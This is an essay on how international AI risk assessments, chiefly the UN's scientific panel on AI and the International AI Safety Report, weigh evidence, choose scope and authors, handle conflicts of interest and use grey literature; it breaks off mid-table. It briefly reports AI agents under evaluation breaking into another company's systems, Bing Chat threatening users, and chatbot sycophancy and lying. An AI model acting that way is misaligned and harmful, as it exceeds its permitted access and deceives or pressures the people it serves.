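# How an international scientific assessment of AI risk should weigh evidence from outside the frontier labs

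## What an assessment does and where evidence about AI comes from

An international scientific assessment is a review in which experts, at the request of governments, judge what existing research on a question shows and how certain the findings are. The experts read what others have published rather than doing new research. They decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence and report where the findings agree, where they conflict and what nobody has studied. This gives governments a shared account of the facts to use in negotiations, but leaves the negotiating to them. People who write assessments often say that their work should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

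In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, compared these two labour studies in its first publication, the Preliminary Report, and concluded that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. The Panel contributed a judgement about existing evidence; it did not survey workers or recommend labour laws. Readers can dispute that judgement because the American figure covers only young workers, and the Panel mentions no such limit on the Danish one. The results may therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with institutions.

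Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold much of the information an assessor would want about those models. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Outside evidence comes from anyone else, including universities, government institutes, journalists, courts, users and affected communities. It is uneven in quality and often late. An assessor has to decide how far to trust outside evidence and the labs' own accounts when the two differ or only one exists.

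### Four assessment bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists write its reports, mostly unpaid and alongside their regular jobs, while governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that a full cycle takes six to seven years. He says approval has grown harder as climate change has become more politically contested.

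Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 to do for living nature what the IPCC does for the climate. The two bodies divide the work in much the same way. Experts assess the evidence and draft the reports, and governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. In both bodies, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure. Oweke puts the IPBES cycle at three years.

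The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition and had full discretion over the text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and governments do not approve the wording. The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the work of the UN's new panel.

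The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and write the reports themselves. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members had full discretion over the *Preliminary Report*, which they published on 1 July 2026 as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. The Panel reports annually and has timed its next report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports it can issue thematic briefs, which go through lighter scientific scrutiny. The first, announced on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke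 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

These bodies give governments very different amounts of say. The standard account of what that choice buys and costs comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, and from the journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They proposed that scientific information influences decisions only when the people who are supposed to use it find three qualities in it:

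- **Credibility**: the user sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Legitimacy**: the user sees the process as unbiased and fair, with due attention to the values and circumstances of those it affects.
- **Relevance**, which Cash and colleagues call salience: the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.

All of these are judgements by a particular audience. In one of the team's examples, about a shrinking aquifer on the US Great Plains, state officials trust the state geological survey's study because the survey has the best geologists and sends its work to peer review. Local landowners distrust it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. Most users can't check the science themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part, which organisations lent their names, and whether interests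 seem to have influenced the result.

An assessment can fail by falling short on just one quality. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was a large scientific undertaking, but its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. The early IPCC faced a legitimacy problem when participants from developing countries began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

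Fixing one weakness can create another. When officials help plan an assessment, the experts are more likely to ask useful questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the answers. Excluding officials makes the science look more independent, but the assessment becomes less relevant and the process seems less fair. But Cash and colleagues point out that adding scientists from developing countries can improve all three qualities together, because they bring missing knowledge and a wider sense of ownership.

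It is fair to question how far to rely on this framework, which rests on a literature review, a series of workshops, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries. The team offers no measure of how much credibility or legitimacy is enough, and acknowledges that it found no formula for balancing the three qualities. The framework is most useful as a list of the ways an assessment can fail. Governments used it in roughly that way, and the same three qualities appear in the outcome of the 2010 Busan meeting that prepared for the creation of IPBES.

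The negotiations over the UN Panel fit the framework closely. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating the Panel's experts and a loose channel through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Developing countries were mostly seeking legitimacy and the Global North credibility, though each side would presumably have claimed both. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, though four of its 40 members hold their main posts at such firms.

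The choice of evidence involves the same trade-off. An assessment that relied wholly on lab data could be technically detailed and current, but a government whose citizens hardly appear in those data would have reason to doubt that the findings were fair to them or very useful.

### Who produces the evidence on AI

Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Preliminary Report. Institutions in the United States accounted for 59 such models, those in China for 35 and those in the rest of the world for 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, against 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. These figures cover only models that somebody judged notable and clusters that somebody knows about. They also show who builds AI, not who studies it. A university can send questions to a commercial model and analyse the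 replies, but it can't inspect the training data or the model's internal workings unless the company gives it access.

Governments don't have much better access to evidence. The law requires developers to disclose some information, but the Panel writes that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Developers also largely design the safety tests for their own systems. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent third parties carry out standard assessments.

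The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by who produces them, who can check them and how old they usually are when an assessor gets them. The ages are approximate and vary a good deal from case to case.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can check it | Usual age on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests on a lab's own models | Frontier labs, sometimes with an outside tester | The lab; outsiders in part, if they have access to the model | Days to weeks |
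| Usage logs and internal incident records | Frontier labs | The lab alone, unless it shares them | Whatever the lab decides |
| Public benchmark scores | Universities, non-profit groups, labs | Anyone with access to the model and the questions | Weeks to months |
| Government evaluations | State AI institutes | The institute and the lab; the public often sees a summary | Weeks to months |
| Academic papers and preprints | Universities, independent researchers | Other researchers, while the same model version stays available | Months to two years |
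| Journalism and incident databases | Reporters, users, database editors | Anyone who can trace the original account | Days to months |
| Court files | The parties to a case | The opposing side and the judge; the public, where files are open | Often years |
| Surveys and fieldwork | Social scientists, campaign groups, communities | People who know the place; repeat studies are costly | One to several years |

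Only a model's maker can generally check the newest evidence about it in full. By the time outsiders have done a careful study, the lab has often replaced the model. For this reason, the Preliminary Report combines data from different years. Its benchmark scores run to the spring of 2026, its counts of models and computing power are for 2025, and its figure for how many teachers use AI (about a third) is from 2024.

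A figure's age matters more in this field than in most. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold in a year, the interval between the Panel's reports. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

If a benchmark's questions are public, a model may have memorised the answers during training, so test makers increasingly keep the questions private. This makes the benchmark harder for anyone else to inspect.

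Reports from users and journalists are a partial exception to this pattern, because they can be both recent and open to checking. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant, and users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it. Outsiders could document the behaviour, but only Microsoft could explain which technical and organisational choices had led to it.

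Outside evidence on AI is often good on what happened, poor on why it happened, and even poorer on how often it happens. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, but no settled rule defines what counts as an incident or who must report one. A rising count may therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention to incidents.

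### The evidence dilemma and the dispute over standards

Policymakers who have to act on such material face what both AI bodies call the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe it as AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The UN Panel writes that policymakers need evidence to decide, but by the time it exists it may be too late. This wording is one-sided because it leaves out the risk of premature rules. An assessor who is supposed to inform without prescribing would do better to include it.

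It is harder to decide how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued in an essay that policies that commit policymakers heavily should rest on strong evidence of the risks they address.

Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard of evidence favours inaction, because the way evidence is produced skews it. Companies disclose selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure. They can spot a chatbot's openly prejudiced remarks and train them away, but subtler associations persist. A harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. Engineers discounted warnings before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal tenth launch partly because the first nine had succeeded. AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, and many have worked for, or taken money from, the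 companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. A government that applies a strict standard to such evidence will overlook the risks missing from it.

Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used demands for more proof to delay regulation. Their remedy is to treat two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, document risks or report incidents. Ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, they write, but it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing information.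 They list 15 process measures. By their tally in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, and the United Kingdom and the United States had one each.

The argument that the evidence is a skewed sample is strong, but the argument about the direction of the skew is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A company intent only on hiding danger would be very unlikely to disclose that. Researchers, too, can gain attention from alarming results. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible but do not estimate the cost of compliance.

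By 2025 Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors were themselves warning that industries had used inconclusive studies to stall. They argued that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. They proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public, and monitor harms once systems are in use. They also wanted governments to protect good-faith outside researchers, who often have to break a model's terms of service to test its safeguards and so risk a ban or a lawsuit. The group still emphasized marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible.

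So the two camps now agree on much of what a government should do first, but they still differ over the burden of proof for anything stronger. Establishing marginal risk requires data on the harm with AI and without it, and such data are scarcest for rare and catastrophic events. Insisting on the data therefore means waiting longest where a mistake would do the most harm, though waiving the requirement leaves little protection against acting on a scare.

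An assessor can stay out of that dispute, since setting the threshold for action is up to governments. But the assessor can't responsibly write "no evidence of harm" without explaining what it means. The phrase may mean that people looked carefully and found nothing, that nobody looked, or that a company has the data and hasn't shared them. A government would want to respond differently in each case.

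With AI, the less comforting readings are often correct. Public evidence is scarce even for harms that clearly occur. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but they find only limited systematic data on how common or severe it is.

The labs hold some of the missing data, because they can observe how people use the models they host. But they decide what to release, and the UN Panel notes that they have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Developers cannot observe how people use models that anyone can download.

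Other harms occur where few researchers work. Evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and the economic studies mostly cover large firms and formal jobs. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text, and safeguards may not match how people use the technology locally. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa conducted in a local language through mobile money. It returned to the problem in a brief that the UN Innovation Network listed in November 2026 as its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. There the Panel suggested that countries could measure performance in their own languages using test sets that native speakers help to write. Without such a test set, an assessor may have little more than English-language scores to judge how safe a model is for people who only use it in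 other languages.

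## Setting the scope and choosing the authors

The scope of an assessment, decided before anyone weighs the evidence, excludes even good studies on other subjects. At the IPCC and IPBES, governments help decide the scope. The two AI bodies mostly chose their own, within limits that governments had set.

### What each AI report covers

The 2026 AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and only emerging risks, meaning those at the frontier. Evidence from places where people use AI can still qualify. The report has chapters on criminal use, cyberattacks, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy, and Bengio and colleagues write that some emerging risks have already caused documented harm. Bartlett and colleagues' 2022 study of discrimination in consumer lending, which the UN Panel cites, would probably fall outside both limits, because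 lending software does one job and the second edition dropped bias as a topic.

Besides the division of labour with the UN Panel, Bengio gives another reason for the narrower scope in his foreword: careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Both reasons are sensible, but the narrower scope makes the assessment more dependent on the labs. Outsiders can test a model for bias, and copyright disputes produce court records, but evidence on what the newest models can do comes much more often from their makers. An editor who cuts bias and copyright to make room for frontier risks therefore also changes the mix of sources, perhaps without meaning to.

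The UN Panel divided its Preliminary Report into seven domains:

1. the science of AI and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, technical systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

Fieldwork fits easily into most of these. Under the sixth, for example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports work by Nigatu and colleagues (2025) on Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned a message about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The AI Safety Report could include this as a reliability failure, but it would have less room to discuss the wider pattern in who gets bad translations.

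If two bodies split the work, some topics will go uncovered unless someone checks that the UN Panel takes up what the AI Safety Report has dropped. Copyright may be one of them. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Preliminary Report mentions copyright claims only as an obstacle to building AI capacity around the world.

Neither assessment has a chapter on military uses. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confine the UN Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel takes this limit to exclude military chemical and biological misuse as well, though it still discusses misuse by non-state groups. Armed forces have presumably learned a good deal about how people supervise fast automated systems under pressure, but the Panel can't use their experience as evidence,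 even though the question matters for civilian systems too. The Panel explains the exclusion in its last pages. It should explain it at the front, because a government reading a list of AI's risks could mistake the absence of weapons for a judgement about them.

Within those limits the members chose the domains themselves. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The whole Panel picked the seven themes it considered most pressing for policy, and members then ranked the working groups and joined the ones that suited them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get much fuller treatment than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of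 some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its topics. Bengio explained who chose the themes, but not how they decided which were most pressing. The Panel could largely answer the question by publishing a list of the topics it considered and rejected, with reasons.

### The dispute over the definition

The definition of AI also sets the scope. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, compared this with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision removed both phrases. The European Union's AI Act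 of 2024 restored the reference to design but not the reference to humans. The Panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

Salvaggio argues that much of the report leaves out the people who build AI. The Panel writes, for instance, that chatbots have "developed" sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In his account, companies strengthened that tendency by training models on human ratings, and executives then released the product. Governments without their own AI researchers may rely on the Panel's wording and look for faults in the machine when they should examine a firm's decisions. He considers the IPCC a better model because it reminds readers year after year that people cause global warming.

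The best answer to Salvaggio is that the Panel names the builders elsewhere. It devotes a section to how few actors have trained frontier models, criticises imbalances in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" AI, and traces one group of harms mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage he praises. A definition, by contrast, has to pick out the things under study, including systems that behave in ways nobody intended. His climate comparison also works less well than he thinks, because scientists found from evidence that humans are responsible for warming and didn't first need to write that into the meaning of "climate". And he overreaches when he attributes models' lying to how developers prompted them. A company can be responsible for behaviour it didn't want or foresee, and an assessor needs to be able to describe such behaviour plainly.

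Still, the definition's wording can affect which evidence assessors look for. If they ask what a system does, they will turn to model tests, but if they ask who decided that it should work that way, they will want product decisions, court files and accounts from people who label training data, much of which outsiders produce. Salvaggio finds almost nothing in the report about the labellers' working conditions. The Panel knows about the gap, since it lists data annotation among the parts of the AI supply chain that need more study. It could, without losing anything, add one sentence to the definition saying that people and companies build these systems, set their goals and choose where to release them.

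### Choosing the authors

The General Assembly asked for 40 people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, drawn from different disciplines and balanced by region and gender. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees couldn't apply. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

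The United States complained that the selection was "nontransparent". This complaint came with a broader refusal to let international bodies govern AI, but it has some merit, because the published criteria don't show how reviewers got from 2,600 names to 40. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine supported the initiative but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

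The terms of the post also influenced who applied. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to write in English, and the position was unpaid. According to Bengio, most members then had two or three meetings a week. These terms suit a professor whose university counts such service as part of the job much better than they suit a nurse or a freelance reporter.

The UN clearly tried to avoid the early IPCC's shortage of scientists from developing countries. The table sorts the people listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by nationality into the UN's regional groups, and counts the United States, Israel and Türkiye with the Western group.

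| Regional group | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% |

Counting members by nationality makes the Panel look more geographically diverse than it is. Of the eight African members, three work at universities in the United States, Canada and Switzerland. A fourth is a professor in Luxembourg, though he also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis both teach at American universities. All these members may know a lot about conditions in their home countries, but anyone who wants authors who see AI in daily use in Kampala or Karachi should consider where candidates work as well as their nationality.

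The AI Safety Report has a much narrower writing team. Nearly all of its 33 writers list employers in Europe or North America, and its international advisers only comment on drafts. Bengio serves both bodies, as do Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are members of the UN Panel and senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, readers shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports as two independent confirmations.

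Computer scientists dominate the UN Panel, but it also includes a philosopher, a scholar of children's rights, a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund and a health executive who trained as a physician. No member's entry mentions work as a trade unionist, a practising lawyer or an organiser in an affected community. The open call invited experts in ethics, rights and international law, but the appointment criteria put expertise "in AI and related fields" first, which makes it easier to find people who know the technology than people who know the places where it is used.

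Maria Ressa, the co-chair, is the panel's only journalist. One reason to include a journalist on a scientific panel is that much of the evidence on harm from AI comes from news reports. An experienced reporter can judge whether a story rests on two sources or one, which few computer scientists have had to learn to do. Ressa could end up judging her own stories, since her work has documented how online platforms amplify disinformation. But the scientists have the same conflict, since the Preliminary Report cites papers by several panel members. A rule that authors don't rate evidence from their own work would cover both professions.

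Practitioners such as teachers and nurses also have a good claim to a place, but a panel of 40 has room for very few, and one nurse can't represent the whole profession. The working groups could consult many more. The resolution allows informal consultation with outside experts, and Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a mechanism for it.

### The pollination assessment

IPBES ran into trouble early on over two of the authors it chose for its pollination assessment, which it decided to carry out in December 2013. Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal (2017), in *First thematic assessment on pollination*, point out that the topic had practical advantages. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had already coordinated several projects on it, so IPBES could build on an existing appraisal and recruit from a network of experts. But the subject also included a long-running fight over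 neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that many blame for bee deaths.

Of the 62 experts whose names became known in 2014, one worked for Syngenta and one for Bayer, both makers of agricultural chemicals. Many scientists saw a conflict of interest that put the credibility of IPBES itself at risk. Others defended the selection, arguing that company scientists brought a different kind of knowledge or that their presence would help the results reach the companies.

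The protest reached *Nature* on 11 December 2014 in a letter by Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs (2014), *Publishing: Biodiversity reports need author rules*. Larigauderie (2015), the head of the IPBES secretariat, replied in the same journal five weeks later in *Pollinator assessment*, and IPBES later adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The order of events probably made things worse, because rules that come after a protest can't easily persuade people that the original choice of authors was sound.

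The IPCC's policy (2024), one example of such rules, defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. If the circumstances could lead a reasonable person to question an author's objectivity, the author has a potential conflict and must disclose it. The policy treats bias, a strongly held point of view, as a separate problem. This distinction is useful because an author can step aside from a chapter that affects her employer, whereas an assessment has to balance her opinions with other people's. For example, the AI Safety Report's writing team included both Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had disagreed in print about how much evidence regulation needs.

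The pollination report came out in 2016. IUCN's *Biodiversity assessment reports on pollination and on scenarios and modelling launched* welcomed its use of the Red List of threatened species, which IUCN, a global conservation union, compiles. Future Earth's *Bees in decline* credited IPBES with going further than any other major assessment in including knowledge from Indigenous people, farmers and industry, and so treated as a strength what critics had called a conflict of interest. Neither organisation was a detached reviewer, because the report drew substantially on IUCN's data, and Anne Larigauderie had earlier directed a research programme that helped to start IPBES and whose projects Future Earth had taken over.

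The report also reached the readers whom the Global Biodiversity Assessment had failed to interest. The parties to the biodiversity convention had asked their secretariat to bring IPBES's work to the convention's scientific advisers. *Summary for policymakers of the assessment report of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016) reached the advisers that April.

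Others were less satisfied. IDDRI, a French policy institute, found blind spots and missing disciplines, and wanted more social science on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. Duperray and colleagues concluded that IPBES's procedures and its selection of experts had muted the argument over pesticides. They also considered the selection political because it took account of candidates' scientific and policy positions. It would be hard to prove whether two company scientists out of 62 changed a finding, but readers who distrust the authors may well discount the conclusions either way.

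### The UN Panel's members and donors

Two in 62 is about 3%. The share is 10% on the UN Panel, where four members have primary posts at large US technology firms, by Tony Oweke's count for the Council on Foreign Relations. They are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford.

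The count depends on what qualifies as a tie. Google DeepMind is a frontier lab, while Salesforce mainly sells business software. Outside the United States, one member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and another is chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, a company he co-founded. Several of the academics have started firms. Non-profit posts should be considered too, because any group that raises money to reduce a risk has some interest in how seriously an assessment treats that risk. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation.

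The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and members to keep disclosing them. The United Nations presents this as the main safeguard of the Panel's impartiality. But the resolution doesn't specify who reads the declarations, whether the public can see them or what happens if one shows a problem. Tucker and colleagues found no members' declarations in the Preliminary Report. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of its experts' forms, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

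A disclosure can be short, as their own article shows. A note at the end says that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and an editor's note says that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The Panel's donors include a fund of that name.

The other named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain. The resolution encourages companies and foundations to contribute too, provided the contributions are public. The Panel thanks its donors by name but gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from in-kind help. It plainly needs the support. At his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, after a three-day session in Madrid had settled the report's structure.

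In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts". UN documents confirm only that private money is allowed, that a private fund helps to pay for the Panel and that members must declare their interests. They don't show what else a donor has invested in, or how the UN handled any conflict it recognised. Under a definition like the IPCC's, a conflict can exist without having affected anyone's judgement, so the acknowledgement doesn't prove that money influenced a finding, though it does make it harder to defend keeping the details private.

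The documents are more reassuring about government influence. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The UN states that it neither reviews nor approves the findings, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with editing answer to the Panel on content. However, the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it that job.

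### Options for handling industry experts

A ban on authors with industry ties is the easiest rule for outsiders to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended one for the panel's core committee, which would also exclude people with direct ties to governments. Companies would give their views through an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. But a ban would also exclude useful knowledge, some of it about places that assessments tend to miss. It would remove Tadesse, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and is one of the few members who work in Africa. Professors with research grants from the same companies could stay unless the rule covered grants too.

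The AI Safety Report uses companies only as reviewers. None of its writers lists a frontier lab as an employer, but 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the draft, as did about 30 civil-society organisations. This lets company staff correct mistakes about their own systems, while the writers decide what to accept. It seems the best arrangement for most purposes. But a company that gets a sentence softened in review leaves less trace than one whose employee signs the report, so the arrangement works only if outsiders can find out what the companies asked for.

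Recusal keeps company experts on the team but takes them off the passages where their employer has something to gain or lose. A draft UNEP policy for another UN science panel moves in this direction by applying its rules according to each person's responsibilities. One page of the Preliminary Report shows why recusal might matter. It calls open-source AI a critical pillar of the technology, while also discussing the risks, and its examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Employees of all three companies sit on the Panel. They may have had nothing to do with that page, but readers can't tell because the members sign the report as a whole. The Panel also currently opens every working group's drafts and meetings to all members, which prevents overlap between groups. It would have to change this, because recusal would have little effect if the recused person could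 still sit in on the discussion.

Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt, and the others depend on it, since nobody can enforce a ban or a recusal without knowing who has which interests. Because readers learn only whom to suspect from disclosure alone, Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee with recusal rules in addition to published declarations, and pooled funding so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work.

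Members have three-year terms, so a ban would do little for the report due in May 2027 unless some of them resigned. But the Panel could publish itemised declarations and donor amounts before then, name who drafted each section, and keep company employees from working on passages about their employers' products or about rules that would bind those employers. For the next selection, the reviewer-only model is the better choice for frontier labs, with room for company scientists who mainly contribute knowledge of how people use AI in places where few others study it. Governments can write such a rule into the Panel's terms at the General Assembly's 82nd session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the Panel.

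## Checking sources that were not peer reviewed

Once the authors are chosen, they have to decide what they may cite. Academic journals send papers to outside experts before publishing them, so an assessor who cites only journals can rely partly on this peer review. But agencies, companies, campaign groups and research institutes also publish a great deal themselves, often without any outside check. This material is called grey literature. The IPCC has long used it, and careless use of it led to the best-known error in the IPCC's assessments.

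### Why climate assessments used grey literature

How much grey literature an assessment needs depends on the questions governments ask. In the IPCC's 2001 report, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on the physical science of climate, 59% in the volume on impacts and adaptation, and 36% in the volume on cutting emissions. Bjurström and Polk calculated these shares by classifying about 14,000 references for *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (2011). The rest included books and conference papers, so some of it had been reviewed in another way.

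Hicks and Ward explain that IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may cite government and industry reports for added breadth and depth. Physicists who measure the upper atmosphere publish in journals, but an agriculture ministry that estimates future wheat harvests usually writes a report for its own government, and the people who know what a power station costs to build mostly work for companies. If the IPCC had cited only journals, it could have covered the atmosphere well, but it would have had much less to report about farming in countries with few universities, or about what governments could do.

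### The Himalayan glacier error

In the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts, the authors of the Asia chapter wrote that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, at the current rate of warming, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 was "very high". They added that the glaciers' total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The date was wrong by centuries. It had reached the chapter in four steps:

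1. In 1996 the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov estimated, in a UNESCO publication, that all the glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350.
2. In 1999 two magazines, *Down to Earth* in India and *New Scientist* in Britain, reported that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Both drew on the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, whom *New Scientist* had interviewed. The report that Hasnain's working group wrote that year doesn't contain the date.
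3. In 2005 the conservation group WWF repeated the claim in a report on glaciers in Nepal, India and China, and cited *New Scientist*.
4. In 2007 the IPCC authors cited WWF.

Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, and three colleagues traced this error in a letter to *Science* in January 2010. They suggested that somebody had turned 2350 into 2035. This is persuasive because Kotlyakov's two area figures appear in the IPCC's text beside the wrong year, but nobody has established who swapped the digits.

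Checking the claim against the rest of the chapter could have exposed the mistake. A few lines earlier, the chapter put the area of the Himalayan glaciers at about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, so the ice could hardly shrink from 500,000 square kilometres. A nearby table listed the retreat of one glacier, the Pindari, as 2,840 metres in 121 years and gave the rate as 135 metres a year, when the correct rate is about 23.

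Several reviewers saw problems. The Japanese government asked how certain the authors were. Another reviewer noticed that the glaciers couldn't both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometres. Hayley Fowler, a hydrologist at Newcastle University, pointed to a paper with measurements suggesting that some large glaciers in the Karakoram were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the paper, and they then published the passage without changing the date.

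On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders withdrew the estimate and wrote that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. The date was not in the summary for policymakers or in the volume on physical science, where glaciologists had done the writing, so the error did little damage to the assessment's main findings. But a reader in Nepal or northern India might reasonably have thought the sentence giving the date was the most important in the chapter.

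### Three other disputed claims

Journalists and critics then searched the 2007 report for similar mistakes. They found three claims that soon became well known, each with a different problem.

| Claim in the 2007 report | Source behind it | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
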